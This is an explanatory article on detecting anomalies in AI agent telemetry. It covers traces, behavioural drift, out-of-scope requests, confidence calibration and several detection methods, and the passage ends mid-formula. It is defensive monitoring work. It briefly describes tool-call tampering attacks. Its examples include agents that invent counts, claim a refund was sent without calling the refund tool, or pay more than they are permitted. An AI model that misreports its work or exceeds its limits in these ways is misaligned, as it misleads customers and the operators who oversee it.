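# Anomaly detection on AI agent telemetry: behavioural drift, out-of-scope conversations and confidence calibration

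## What do an agent's logs record, and what counts as an anomaly?

Anomaly detection on AI agent telemetry uses statistical and machine-learning methods to find unusual behaviour in the records that AI agents produce as they work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools, instructions and memory, to carry out tasks such as answering customers or writing code. The software around the model, called its harness, consists of the system prompt, tools, memory handling and default settings. An agent's telemetry includes messages, tool calls, timings, errors and counts of tokens (the words or pieces of words in a model's input and output).

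Operators use these records to answer three questions. They need to compare the records with past behaviour to tell if the agent has changed, and with a declared scope to tell if a conversation has left the purpose for which they deployed the agent. To tell if the agent's stated confidence predicts whether it is right, they need verified outcomes.

### One refund request

Take an invented case. A customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the order, tries to issue the refund, gets no reply from the payment system in time, tries again, and tells the customer that £60 is on its way. The run leaves this record:

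| Step | Seconds from start | Tokens in | Tokens out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run (refund agent, version 2.3) | 0.0–10.7 | 8,190 | 186 | none |
| – Model call | 0.1–2.0 | 1,850 | 42 | none |
| – Tool call: look up order | 2.0–2.4 | | | none |
| – Model call | 2.5–4.1 | 2,010 | 38 | none |
| – Tool call: issue refund | 4.1–7.1 | | | timeout |
| – Model call | 7.2–8.2 | 2,100 | 36 | none |
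| – Tool call: issue refund | 8.2–8.9 | | | none |
| – Model call | 9.0–10.6 | 2,230 | 70 | none |

Each row is a span, one timed step, and the eight spans form a trace, the linked spans for one request. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own ID, its trace's ID and the ID of its parent, the larger step that contains it. The top span, here the agent run, has no parent. These IDs let software rebuild the tree of spans even when they come from different machines. If the customer returns ten minutes later to ask when the money will arrive, the reply creates a second trace in the same session, which is one continuous conversation or task.

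Engineers mostly want such a record for troubleshooting. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The cause could be the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries. Adding up the times for the refund gives 6.1 seconds for model calls and 4.1 seconds for tool calls, including 3.0 seconds for the call that timed out. The input tokens rise from one model call to the next because the harness resends the conversation so far each time.

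### A common vocabulary, still unfinished

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes a common format for telemetry and the software to collect it. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the names of span types and fields, so a monitor built for one agent has some chance of working on another. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the span for the agent run, which can carry the agent's name and version, a conversation ID, the model, token counts and any error. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the spans beneath it. A model-call span has separate fields for the model the application requested, the model that answered and the reason the output ended, such as "stop" for a natural end or "length" for an output that hit its limit. A tool span holds the tool's name and, after a failure, the type of error.

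Few of these fields are compulsory. For a model call, the conventions always require only the operation and the provider. They recommend token counts, and they call for a conversation ID only when one is available. Tool calls may also go unrecorded, because applications often run tools in their own code, where automatic instrumentation may miss them and developers have to add the spans by hand. Two shops with identical agents could therefore have quite different records of the same refund.

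The conventions for logging this data are also still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. The vendor TrueFoundry (2026) noted that by August 21 the repository had no official release and was still labelled "Development". This matters for anomaly detection because a change in logging can look like a change in the agent's behaviour. For example, under the conventions, the count of input tokens should include tokens served from a cache. If a logging library that used to leave them out starts to include them, the average input count jumps overnight.

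### What the logs leave out

The table leaves out what the customer and the agent said to each other, as logs do by default. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, messages and outputs unless the operator opts in, because this text is sensitive and often large. Storage costs money, regulations may apply, and the engineers who need the timings may not be entitled to read customers' messages. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in, so a default record of the refund includes the call to the refund tool but not the £60 or the order number.

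An operator can keep the text by writing it onto the spans, or by putting it in a separate store with its own access controls and leaving only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option best suited to manageable volumes and to settings where privacy rules don't apply or are already met, such as testing before release. It recommends the second for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. Without the text, later monitors can still use timings and token counts to detect that runs have grown longer, but they can't identify what a customer was asking about.

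Reasoning and permissions are often missing too. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and context, while fewer record why the agent acted or what it had permission to do. The reviewed systems keep message text more freely than OpenTelemetry does by default, so their logs are probably more detailed than those of many live deployments. The paper's explanation is that software can observe a tool call directly, whereas the agent has to expose its reasoning and somebody has to attach the permission to the action. Some tools infer the reasoning afterwards from inputs and outputs instead of recording it. If the shop permits the agent to refund up to £50 without approval, even a full record of the £60 refund will not reveal the breach unless the log also contains that limit.

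When several agents share a job, the record of it may be split across separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents trace their model and tool calls with software built on OpenTelemetry. Engineers can use the traces to find out whether a wrong answer came from sending the request to the wrong agent or from a particular model or tool call. But each agent writes its own log, so engineers have to join the logs to follow one request across agents.

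That use of traces also requires someone to know already that the answer was wrong, and this is the largest gap in what traces record. A span's status can be "Error", "Ok" or "Unset". Unset, the default, means only that the operation finished without an error. In the refund trace, the first call to the payment system timed out and the second finished with no error. But a timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. If the payment system had processed the first request, the customer was refunded twice and received £120, and the trace looks the same as it would for a correct refund. OpenTelemetry has fields for the name of the measure used to evaluate a response, a score label and an explanation, but an evaluator has to fill them in. The evaluator can be a member of staff or an LLM judge, which is a language model that assesses another model's messages or actions.

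An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry pointed out in November 2026. A week without logged refund errors, for example, could be the result of a broken logger.

### Departure and failure

Broadly, an anomaly is a run or a period that departs from its reference by more than a set threshold. Wang and colleagues use the word similarly, for departures from normal or expected behaviour, and treat diagnosing failures as a separate task. Some departures appear in plain signals, such as a repeated call, which detectors trained on past traces can learn to recognise. Others can be found only by comparing the run with what the user wanted.

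A narrower definition ties the word to failure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, a review of how to operate and maintain agents, begin with a formal account of a single faulty step, which they credit to an earlier work called *Who&When*. Write a run as a sequence of states and actions, σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ). Let f(σ) equal 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with action i changed to a normal one. Step i is anomalous if

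f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1,

that is, if the run failed and would have succeeded with that one step put right. In the double refund, the second call to the refund tool qualifies: had the agent checked the status of the first payment instead, the customer would have received £60. The survey finds this account too limited, partly because the fault may lie in the prompt, before the run begins, and partly because a run can complete and still give a wrong answer. It therefore counts as an anomaly anything before, during or after the run that interrupts the task or prevents its effective completion.

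The narrower definition covers failure, which is what operators care about, but it depends on f, which the log does not contain. A monitor can use the log to measure departure from a reference, which gives an operator a reason to look but does not prove harm. For example, an agent may make twelve tool calls in one conversation because the customer is returning six items. A comparison with the past will also miss a mistake that the agent has made since its first day, because that mistake is part of its normal behaviour.

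### Three references

Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's behaviour, over calendar time or within a long session. An operator detects it by comparing recent behaviour with a baseline, which is a sample of past behaviour. Existing logs are enough for this comparison, even if they don't include message text.

An agent's scope is the set of tasks and topics that its operator intends it to handle, and any request outside that set is out of scope. To detect such requests, a monitor compares the text of the conversation with a written statement of the agent's purpose, so it needs both.

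Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence, the probability of success it reports, matches its observed success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% should succeed. The data for this comparison is the hardest to collect, because the outcomes have to come from outside the run, through complaints, bank reversals or checks by staff, often weeks later. The attributes that OpenTelemetry listed for agent runs before the move also don't include stated confidence, so a developer has to make the agent report it and arrange to store it.

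The refund agent can be anomalous in one of these ways and normal in the other two. Suppose someone edits the system prompt in April, and the agent starts asking for a photograph before it approves a claim. The average conversation grows from four messages to seven. This is behavioural drift, but every conversation is still about a refund, and the agent's 90% predictions are still right nine times in ten. The change may be an improvement if asking for photographs deters false claims.

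Suppose that every week since launch, a few customers have asked the shop's agent for help contesting a parking fine. The agent's advice is sound and its high confidence is justified. This week's figures match last month's, so there is no drift or calibration fault. The conversations are still out of scope, because the shop never meant to give legal advice and may be liable for it.

Finally, suppose that the agent has always attached 95% confidence to its refund decisions, and that staff who review 200 of them uphold 160, or 80%. Every conversation was about a refund and the agent's behaviour hasn't changed since launch, so the only problem is that its confidence is too high. If the shop skips review for decisions with confidence above 90%, one in five of those payments or refusals is a mistake.

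### Odd runs and lasting changes

Identifying a single odd run takes different evidence from identifying drift. A conversation with fourteen tool calls, when three or four are usual, stands out on its own, and an engineer can read its trace. The cause may be temporary, such as an outage that ends the same day.

A lasting change in an agent's behaviour can consist entirely of ordinary runs. For example, an agent might use three tool calls in 80% of its baseline conversations and four in the other 20%, an average of 3.2. Two months later the shares have swapped and the average is 3.8. A check for odd runs would pass every conversation in both periods, since three and four calls are both normal, so detecting the change requires comparing the two distributions.

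### How to score a monitor

Suppose staff read 1,000 refund conversations and find a fault in 50 of them, and a monitor had flagged 90 of the 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faults that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are faults, here 40 of 90, or 44%. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags, here 50 of 950, or 5.3%. Even with a false positive rate near 5%, more than half of these alerts are false alarms, and precision falls further as faults become rarer. Accuracy is misleading here because the monitor is right about 940 conversations, while a monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 950.

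Most monitors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more normal cases. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the monitor gives a random faulty case a higher score than a random normal one. For example, if faulty cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and normal cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty case has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common faults are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many alerts will be worth reading.

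All of these measures require someone to establish which flagged cases were really faulty, and all except precision require the same for the cases the monitor let pass. A shop whose staff read only the flagged conversations can calculate precision but not recall, because it has no way to know about the ten faults in the second column. The number of available cases also depends on the unit. For odd runs, a case is one trace or one session, and a busy shop has thousands. For drift, a case is a period such as a week, and an operator may have only a few dozen, with perhaps two or three real changes among them.

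## Can a detector tell a faulty run from a normal one?

Most detectors cannot work on a trace directly, so an engineer first turns each run into a list of numbers, called features. The refund run might become four model calls, three tool calls, two distinct tools, one error, 10.7 seconds, 8,190 input tokens and 186 output tokens. The list is the same length however many steps a run took, so software can measure how much two runs differ.

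An embedding model converts a passage of text into a list of several hundred numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding the arguments of each tool call would give a monitor some chance of catching a refund to an unusual account, which it would miss if it used only counts and timings. This works only if the operator has kept the text.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

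An isolation forest scores a run by how easily random cuts separate it from other runs. The software picks a feature at random, cuts its range at a random value, and repeats until the run is alone. Suppose ordinary refund runs use three to five tool calls and a new one uses 14. A random cut in the number of calls, between 3 and 14, has a nine in eleven chance of landing above 5, which isolates the new run at once, while a run with four calls takes many more cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts, h, over many trees and converts it into the score 2^(−h/c), where c is the average expected for a sample of that size. A score near 1 means the run is unusual. The method needs no labels as long as faults are rare in its training data.

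Support vector data description (SVDD) draws the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal runs. It chooses a centre a and a radius R to minimise

R² + C Σ ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is the amount by which run i's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and C sets the penalty for leaving runs outside. A new run x is anomalous if ‖x − a‖² > R². The software usually transforms the features first, so that the sphere becomes a curved boundary around the original data. SVDD is a one-class detector: it needs examples of normal runs and none of faults.

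Boosted trees need labelled examples of both faulty and normal runs. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether a run has more than six steps, that ends in a number. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosting, fits one small tree, then a second to correct the first one's errors, and continues for many rounds. The sum of the trees' outputs, F(x), gives the probability of a fault as 1/(1 + e^(−F(x))). If the first tree gives every long run a high score, a later one can lower the score of long runs in which a customer returned several items.

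The operator still has to choose a threshold. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, sets it using healthy runs held out from fitting. For a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the score that only 5% of those runs exceed. This requires no examples of faults, but the rate holds only while healthy runs keep looking the same. Dubey fitted a monitor to an agent built on one small model (Qwen2.5 7B), then applied it to an agent with the same tasks and tools but a different model (Llama 3.1 8B). The monitor flagged 75% of the second agent's healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. Refitting it to that agent's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.89.

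### A test on two systems of agents

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on two multi-agent systems. One is a stock market assistant with three agents and nine tools for tasks such as fetching a share price. The other researches and writes documents with nine agents and six tools. The team varied the user's request, the model and the system prompt, which ranged from vague to strict, and recorded the runs with OpenTelemetry. From each trace they took 16 features covering token counts, latency, the path through agents and tools, the prompts and the model.

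A run counted as anomalous if it showed "drift", "cycles" or "errors". Drift here means a wrong path in one run, not a change over time. To identify it, experts wrote down the correct path for each request, and a script compared the run with that path. A run had a cycle if any agent or tool ran more than once, and an error if any span had an error status. Two annotators produced labels for each system. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.98 for the stock assistant and 0.81 for the writing assistant, so the writing assistant's labels are less certain.

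The paper reports 4,275 runs in the stock dataset, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because 525 requests, three system prompts and three models make 4,725 combinations. XGBoost's 14 mistakes and 98.03% accuracy also imply about 710 test runs, or 15% of 4,725. The writing dataset has 894 runs, 573 of them anomalous.

The team trained the detectors on 70% of the runs, tuned them on 15% and tested them on the rest. They fitted SVDD and the isolation forest to normal runs only. K-means used no labels in training. It groups similar runs together, and the team treated runs in small or sparse groups as anomalies. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and fault counts.

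| Detector | Stock: accuracy | Stock: recall | Stock: false positive rate | Writing: accuracy | Writing: recall | Writing: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 98.0% | 97.0% | 0.4% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 12% |
| SVDD | 96.5% | 96.3% | 3% | 89.6% | 97.7% | 24% |
| Isolation forest | 89.1% | 96.8% | 23% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 16% |
| K-means | 85.3% | 95.4% | 31% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 14% |

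Four other methods, which learn from both normal and faulty runs, had accuracies of 88% to 97% on the stock runs and 84% to 94% on the writing runs. SVDD's results are encouraging for an operator with plenty of normal runs and few known faults. But on the writing assistant, it flagged about a quarter of normal runs (12 of 49) despite an overall accuracy of 90%.

About 62% of the stock runs were anomalous, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been about 62% accurate. Faults are much rarer in most live systems, so a larger share of the alerts there would be false.

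The labels also made the task easier than it sounds. Errors are already recorded in the trace, so finding them takes no learning. The rule on cycles is so strict that a run counts as a fault if the assistant is asked to compare two companies and fetches one share price and then the other. The refund agent's retry after a timeout would also count as a fault, even if the first payment never went through. The most important features for XGBoost and SVDD included the total number of steps and the number of unique steps, and a gap between the two directly shows repetition, so the detectors could largely reconstruct the labelling rule. The paper's list of silent failures also includes answers with missing details and context that fails to reach the next agent, but the labels did not cover either.

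XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 faulty stock runs in the test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs typically followed short, wrong paths with no repeats or errors, so their features looked normal. A refund agent that looked up the order and told the customer "your refund is on its way" without ever calling the refund tool would leave a similar trace. Most of the other faulty runs contained a cycle or an error, so recall on faulty runs with neither could be much lower than the overall 97%.

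### Tasks the detector has already seen

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tried to detect attacks rather than ordinary faults and obtained much weaker results from metadata. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, contained 3,797 sessions in which an attacker had altered the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response or both, and 605 clean sessions. The sessions came from 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching a database.

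The metadata features were the name of each tool, a number computed from its arguments and the length of its response. The content features were embeddings of the arguments and the response. Zavrak tested both in two ways. A random split scatters sessions between training and testing, so the detector meets the same tasks in both. A task-disjoint split reserves some tasks entirely for testing. The AUROCs for one type of neural network were:

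| Features | Test tasks also in training | Test tasks new |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

When the detector used metadata, the random split inflated its score by 26 points. For example, a detector might train on 20 sessions of the task "set an alarm for 7 a.m.", where the alarm tool's response is 41 characters long in every clean session. It can then learn that 41 characters is safe for this tool, which helps with another session of the same task but not with a task that has different tools and responses. Zavrak calls this task memorisation. The inflation was smaller with content features, presumably because altered arguments and responses have something in common across tasks.

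When the detectors used content features on new tasks, XGBoost beat every neural network, with an AUROC of 0.975. The information in the features mattered more than the detector's design. Small edits remained hard to detect even with content features. In one test, a neural network caught 87% of sessions in which the attacker had changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those in which only arguments had changed. The content scores may also be somewhat too high, because the attacked sessions all came from one model and the clean ones from eight, so the embeddings could partly reflect that model's writing style. Zavrak checked for this problem with metadata but could not rule it out for content.

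The low metadata score is compatible with Pathak and colleagues' high ones, because these attacks mostly left the choice of tools unchanged, whereas cycles and errors change the quantities that Pathak and colleagues counted. Zavrak's metadata also lacked timings and token counts. But memorisation could have raised Pathak and colleagues' scores. Each stock request appears to have produced nine runs, and the paper gives only the percentages used to split the data. If the team split the runs at random, almost every request in the test set also appeared in training, and the detectors could have learned which requests tend to go wrong. Measuring this effect would require repeating the test on new requests.

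A random split can be a useful test. If a shop's agent handles the same 40 kinds of request every day, its operator needs to know, in part, how well the detector performs on familiar tasks. The task-disjoint score is a better guide to how it will perform on a new product line or a new kind of complaint.

### Failures that nobody planted

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on runs with failures that the researchers had not induced. The data included 376 runs of coding agents from SWE-Gym and 660 runs from tau-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of shops and airlines. The labels recorded whether the agent had completed its task, not whether it had repeated a call.

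On the coding runs, the better detectors that used labels had AUROCs of about 0.82, and an off-the-shelf detector without labels reached 0.77. On the customer service runs, the best detector of either kind reached only 0.67. This is discouraging for the refund agent. Issuing the wrong refund takes about as many steps as issuing the right one, and run length was a weak predictor of failure on tau-bench.

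Run length explained most of the detectors' success on the coding runs. Failed coding runs were shorter than successful ones, whereas in Pathak and colleagues' data, cycles made faulty runs longer. A rule such as "flag any run with more than ten steps" can therefore work for one agent and fail for another.

Run length can also make a sophisticated detector look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues added features describing which steps depended on the results of earlier ones. These features raised the AUROC by 0.147 compared with a straight-line fit to run size, but changed it by only −0.005, indistinguishable from zero, compared with a curved fit. Before paying for a detector that analyses the structure of runs, an operator should check that it outperforms a curve fitted to their length.

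Dubey's monitor also did badly on natural failures. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. The agent stopped silently in seven, invented a count in three and blended unrelated material in one. The monitor caught only one of the three invented counts and ranked the failures no better than chance. The agent was running at a more random setting than the one the monitor had been fitted to, which may partly explain the poor results. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven silent stops and raised no false alarms.

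Simple checks also did well in a larger comparison. One recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of the correct runs. On 120 later runs, the same checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The second check would catch the refund agent that never calls the refund tool. But someone has to write such checks for each kind of task, and they cover only the failures that person anticipated.

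### Learning the rules from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from the names, order, arguments and results of tool calls in past traces. In one test case, an agent at a clinic looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then consults the tool for a medical department. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which normal runs use them. Orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level because either can come first. It then splits each run into short sequences that go down through the levels, and a language model summarises the conditions for each sequence, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

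TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a sequence of steps that did not appear in earlier runs. It also flags a familiar sequence if the conditions don't fit, as when an agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. Unlike counting steps, this method can catch a short run that goes to the wrong place.

TraceAegis was tested on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests, using test sets that appear to have been half abnormal. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. Its published precision implies false positive rates of about 3% and 7%. The same model without TraceAegis caught 78% and 76%, with false positive rates of about 5% and 4%. Most of the gain came from the levels. Without them, the model had to write rules for several medical departments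 at once, and precision on the clinic runs fell from 97% to 65%.

In an exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that an internal team had planted. However, both test agents and the company's own followed fairly fixed procedures. An agent that researches open-ended questions may produce unfamiliar but harmless sequences every day, and TraceAegis would flag them.

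### Finding the faulty step

Knowing which step went wrong saves an engineer from reading the whole trace and lets software return the agent to the point before the mistake. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with four billion parameters, to judge whether a run is faulty and give the number of the first faulty step. The model's input is the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results.

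The detector needed many labelled faults for training, so the team created them by altering one step in a successful run and having a language model continue from there. The altered step might contain flawed reasoning, a pointless detour or a failure to stop once the task was finished. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, and the team paired each with its original. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the label for the faulty step in 94.5% of cases.

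TrajAD had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%, compared with 79% and 69% for the same model before training. It identified the right step and described the fault acceptably in 54% of cases, up from 6%. To test for memorisation, the team trained a version without any of the tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment. On those tasks, this version had a macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version that had trained on them. Its ability to detect faults therefore carried over almost completely to a new domain, but its success at locating them fell from 53% to 38%. All the faults were synthetic, however, and a step that a language model has deliberately spoiled may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistake.

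Zhao and colleagues asked 11 language models to find the decisive mistake in 126 runs with natural failures, whose faulty steps people had marked. GPT-5.5 did best of the 11, choosing the right step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guesses. In separate tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

A fault can also lie outside the agent, in a slow tool or a misdirected message. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten faults of this kind into five applications, each built from several agents. Their dataset matches each of 250 faulty traces to one of 25 clean traces with the same input. They gave language models one trace at a time and asked them to identify the type of fault and the component responsible.

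The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type in 25% of faulty traces, compared with 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31%, and got both right in 22%. These figures are for diagnosis, which is harder than deciding whether a run is faulty, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above. The model also recognised 22 of the 25 clean traces as clean.

The model's performance varied greatly by fault. When allowed three guesses, it identified 24 of 25 failed tools, whose spans carried an error status, but only two of 25 infinite loops, even though its input listed how many times each identical call had occurred. A one-line rule that flags three identical calls would find every loop, since the researchers had confirmed that each one contained at least three. Such checks should be written in ordinary code, and the language model should be used only for what code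 can't check.

The model also recognised only one of 25 cases in which a safety check had wrongly approved a request. The trace in these cases shows a normal-looking approval but not what the policy required. Giving the other models a clean run of the same request for comparison didn't help with this fault, because the check approves the request in that run too. It did help with faults of abnormal size or speed, raising one 14-billion-parameter model's recall by 55 points for oversized outputs and 35 points for slow tools. Operators of live systems rarely have a clean run of the identical request, but they could compare against each tool's typical durations and output sizes instead.

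### During the run or afterwards

Most methods in this field give a result only after the run has ended, which can still help an engineer but is too late to stop an action such as a payment. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, four of nine anomaly detection studies used methods that could give a result while the agent was still working. None of the 16 failure diagnosis studies did.

| Method | What it uses | Timing | Computation |
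|---|---|---|---|
| SVDD, in Pathak and colleagues | Counts, timings, tokens, prompts | After the run | No language model |
| XGBoost, in Zavrak | Text of tool calls and responses | After the run | A small embedding model |
| TraceAegis | Order and text of tool calls | After the run | A language model to write the rules |
| TrajAD | Reasoning, actions and results | Designed for checks every few steps | A 4-billion-parameter model at each check |
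| Diagnosis, in Zhang and colleagues | Full trace or one line per span | After the run | A large language model for each trace |
| Monitor, in Dubey | Text, timings and tool results of each step | At every step | Under a millisecond per step |

Zhang and colleagues paid $16.45 to have DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnose their 275 full traces, and $1.91 when they condensed each span to one line. At those prices, checking 10,000 conversations a day would cost about $600 a day with full traces or $70 with condensed ones. The condensed version was no less accurate at naming the fault on the first guess.

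Dubey's monitor needs little enough compute to run on every step. It predicts each step's features from the previous steps and adds up the errors, so several small errors can trigger an alarm. On an outside collection of 1,882 runs, its AUROC was 0.75, but with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 5% of failures. The errors take time to add up, and 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first mistake. When at least nine steps remained, the monitor caught 51% of failures. A refund agent's runs are usually short, so a wrong payment may well be its last step, leaving the monitor no later steps to use.

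When a check catches a mistake in time, the agent can often correct it. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to their last fact-gathering step and told the agent which check had failed, but not the right answer. The agent then succeeded in 45% of them, compared with 16% when it just tried again. Across all 120 runs, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. The deterministic checks, not the statistical monitor, had flagged the runs for repair.

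## How is a change over time told from ordinary variation?

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and hands 8% of them to a human. The count won't be exactly 80 every day, even if the agent and its customers stay the same. If each conversation independently has an 8% chance of a handoff, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86 percentage points. About 19 days in 20 will have a rate between 6.3% and 9.7%. If the underlying rate rises to 9%, most days will still fall inside that range, so the operator has to combine evidence from many days.

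### Why an unchanged agent varies

A language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. A token with score zᵢ has probability e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T), so a temperature near 0 nearly always gives the top-scoring token. The scores themselves also vary between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the serving hardware, where the other requests in a batch affect the result and successive requests may go to different chips.

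In an agent, one different token early on can lead to a different tool call and then a different outcome. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six configurations of a coding agent ten times each on the same tasks. The share of tasks solved varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. The computing resources available to an agent's tools also affect its results. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model and harness solved 6 percentage points more of the tasks with no resource limits than with the strictest ones.

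Some variation depends on the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no trend, but daily and weekly cycles explained about 20% of its variance and moved it by 14% of the full scale from trough to peak. Server load could be the cause. The study covered one problem and one model, so the cycles may differ in size for other agents, but they are a good reason to compare results from the same time of day and day of the week.

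Customers are probably the largest source of variation for most operators. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions, while one from an expert set off 12. If more experts start to use an agent like this, the average number of actions per prompt will rise even if it treats each user as it did before.

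### Changed requests or changed responses

A rise in handoffs from 8% to 9% can therefore have two different explanations. The table shows both for a shop with only two kinds of conversation.

| Task | Baseline: share | Baseline: handoffs | Requests change: share | Requests change: handoffs | Responses change: share | Responses change: handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel tracking | 60% | 4% | 50% | 4% | 60% | 4% |
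| Refund | 40% | 14% | 50% | 14% | 40% | 16.5% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 100% | 9% | 100% | 9% |

In the first case, customers send more refund claims, but the agent handles each kind of request as it did before. In the second, the agent hands over a larger share of the refund claims it receives. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* calls the first data drift and the second concept drift, and warns that confusing them leads to the wrong repair. For example, if refund claims rise because a batch of kettles is faulty, rewriting the agent's prompt won't fix the problem.

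The simplest way to separate the two is to stratify, which means comparing refunds with refunds and tracking with tracking. To get a single figure, an operator can reweight the new handoff rates r′ᵢ by the old task shares wᵢ:

adjusted rate = Σ wᵢ r′ᵢ.

In the first case this gives 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%, so the apparent change disappears. In the second case the rate stays at 9%.

The full change also splits into a part due to requests and a part due to responses:

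Σ w′ᵢr′ᵢ − Σ wᵢrᵢ = Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) rᵢ + Σ w′ᵢ (r′ᵢ − rᵢ).

This version calculates the effect of the change in shares using the old handoff rates. An equally valid version uses the new rates, and the two can disagree. Suppose the shares move to 50% each while the handoff rate for tracking rises to 12% and the rate for refunds falls to 6%. The total is again 9%. Using the old rates, the change in requests explains the whole one-point increase, and the change in responses explains none of it. Using the new rates, the change in requests lowered the total by 0.6 points, and the change in responses raised it by 1.6 points.

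Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, applied the same kind of split to deaths of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, though the reversed results were statistically significant in only two. With the most complex model, this happened in 76 subsets, and the reversed results were significant in 19. The researchers recommend reporting the results with each reference group. For an agent, the rates for each task are more informative, since they would show at once that something odd had happened to both tasks.

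Stratifying only removes differences that the task labels capture. In Anthropic's data, the gap between novices and experts appeared within every kind of work, so matching sessions by task alone would not remove it. An operator should also base the labels on the customer's request, not the agent's actions, because otherwise a change in the agent could move conversations between groups.

A change in requests can still be a problem. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared sets of real user prompts using MAUVE, an embedding-based measure of similarity that falls towards 0 as the sets diverge. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between prompts from different regions, so a launch in a new country may change an agent's requests far more than several months of ordinary trading. Small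 models trained on one group of users also lost an average of 88% of comparisons to models trained on the group being served.

### Comparing two periods

For a rate, the standard two-sample test divides the difference by its standard error:

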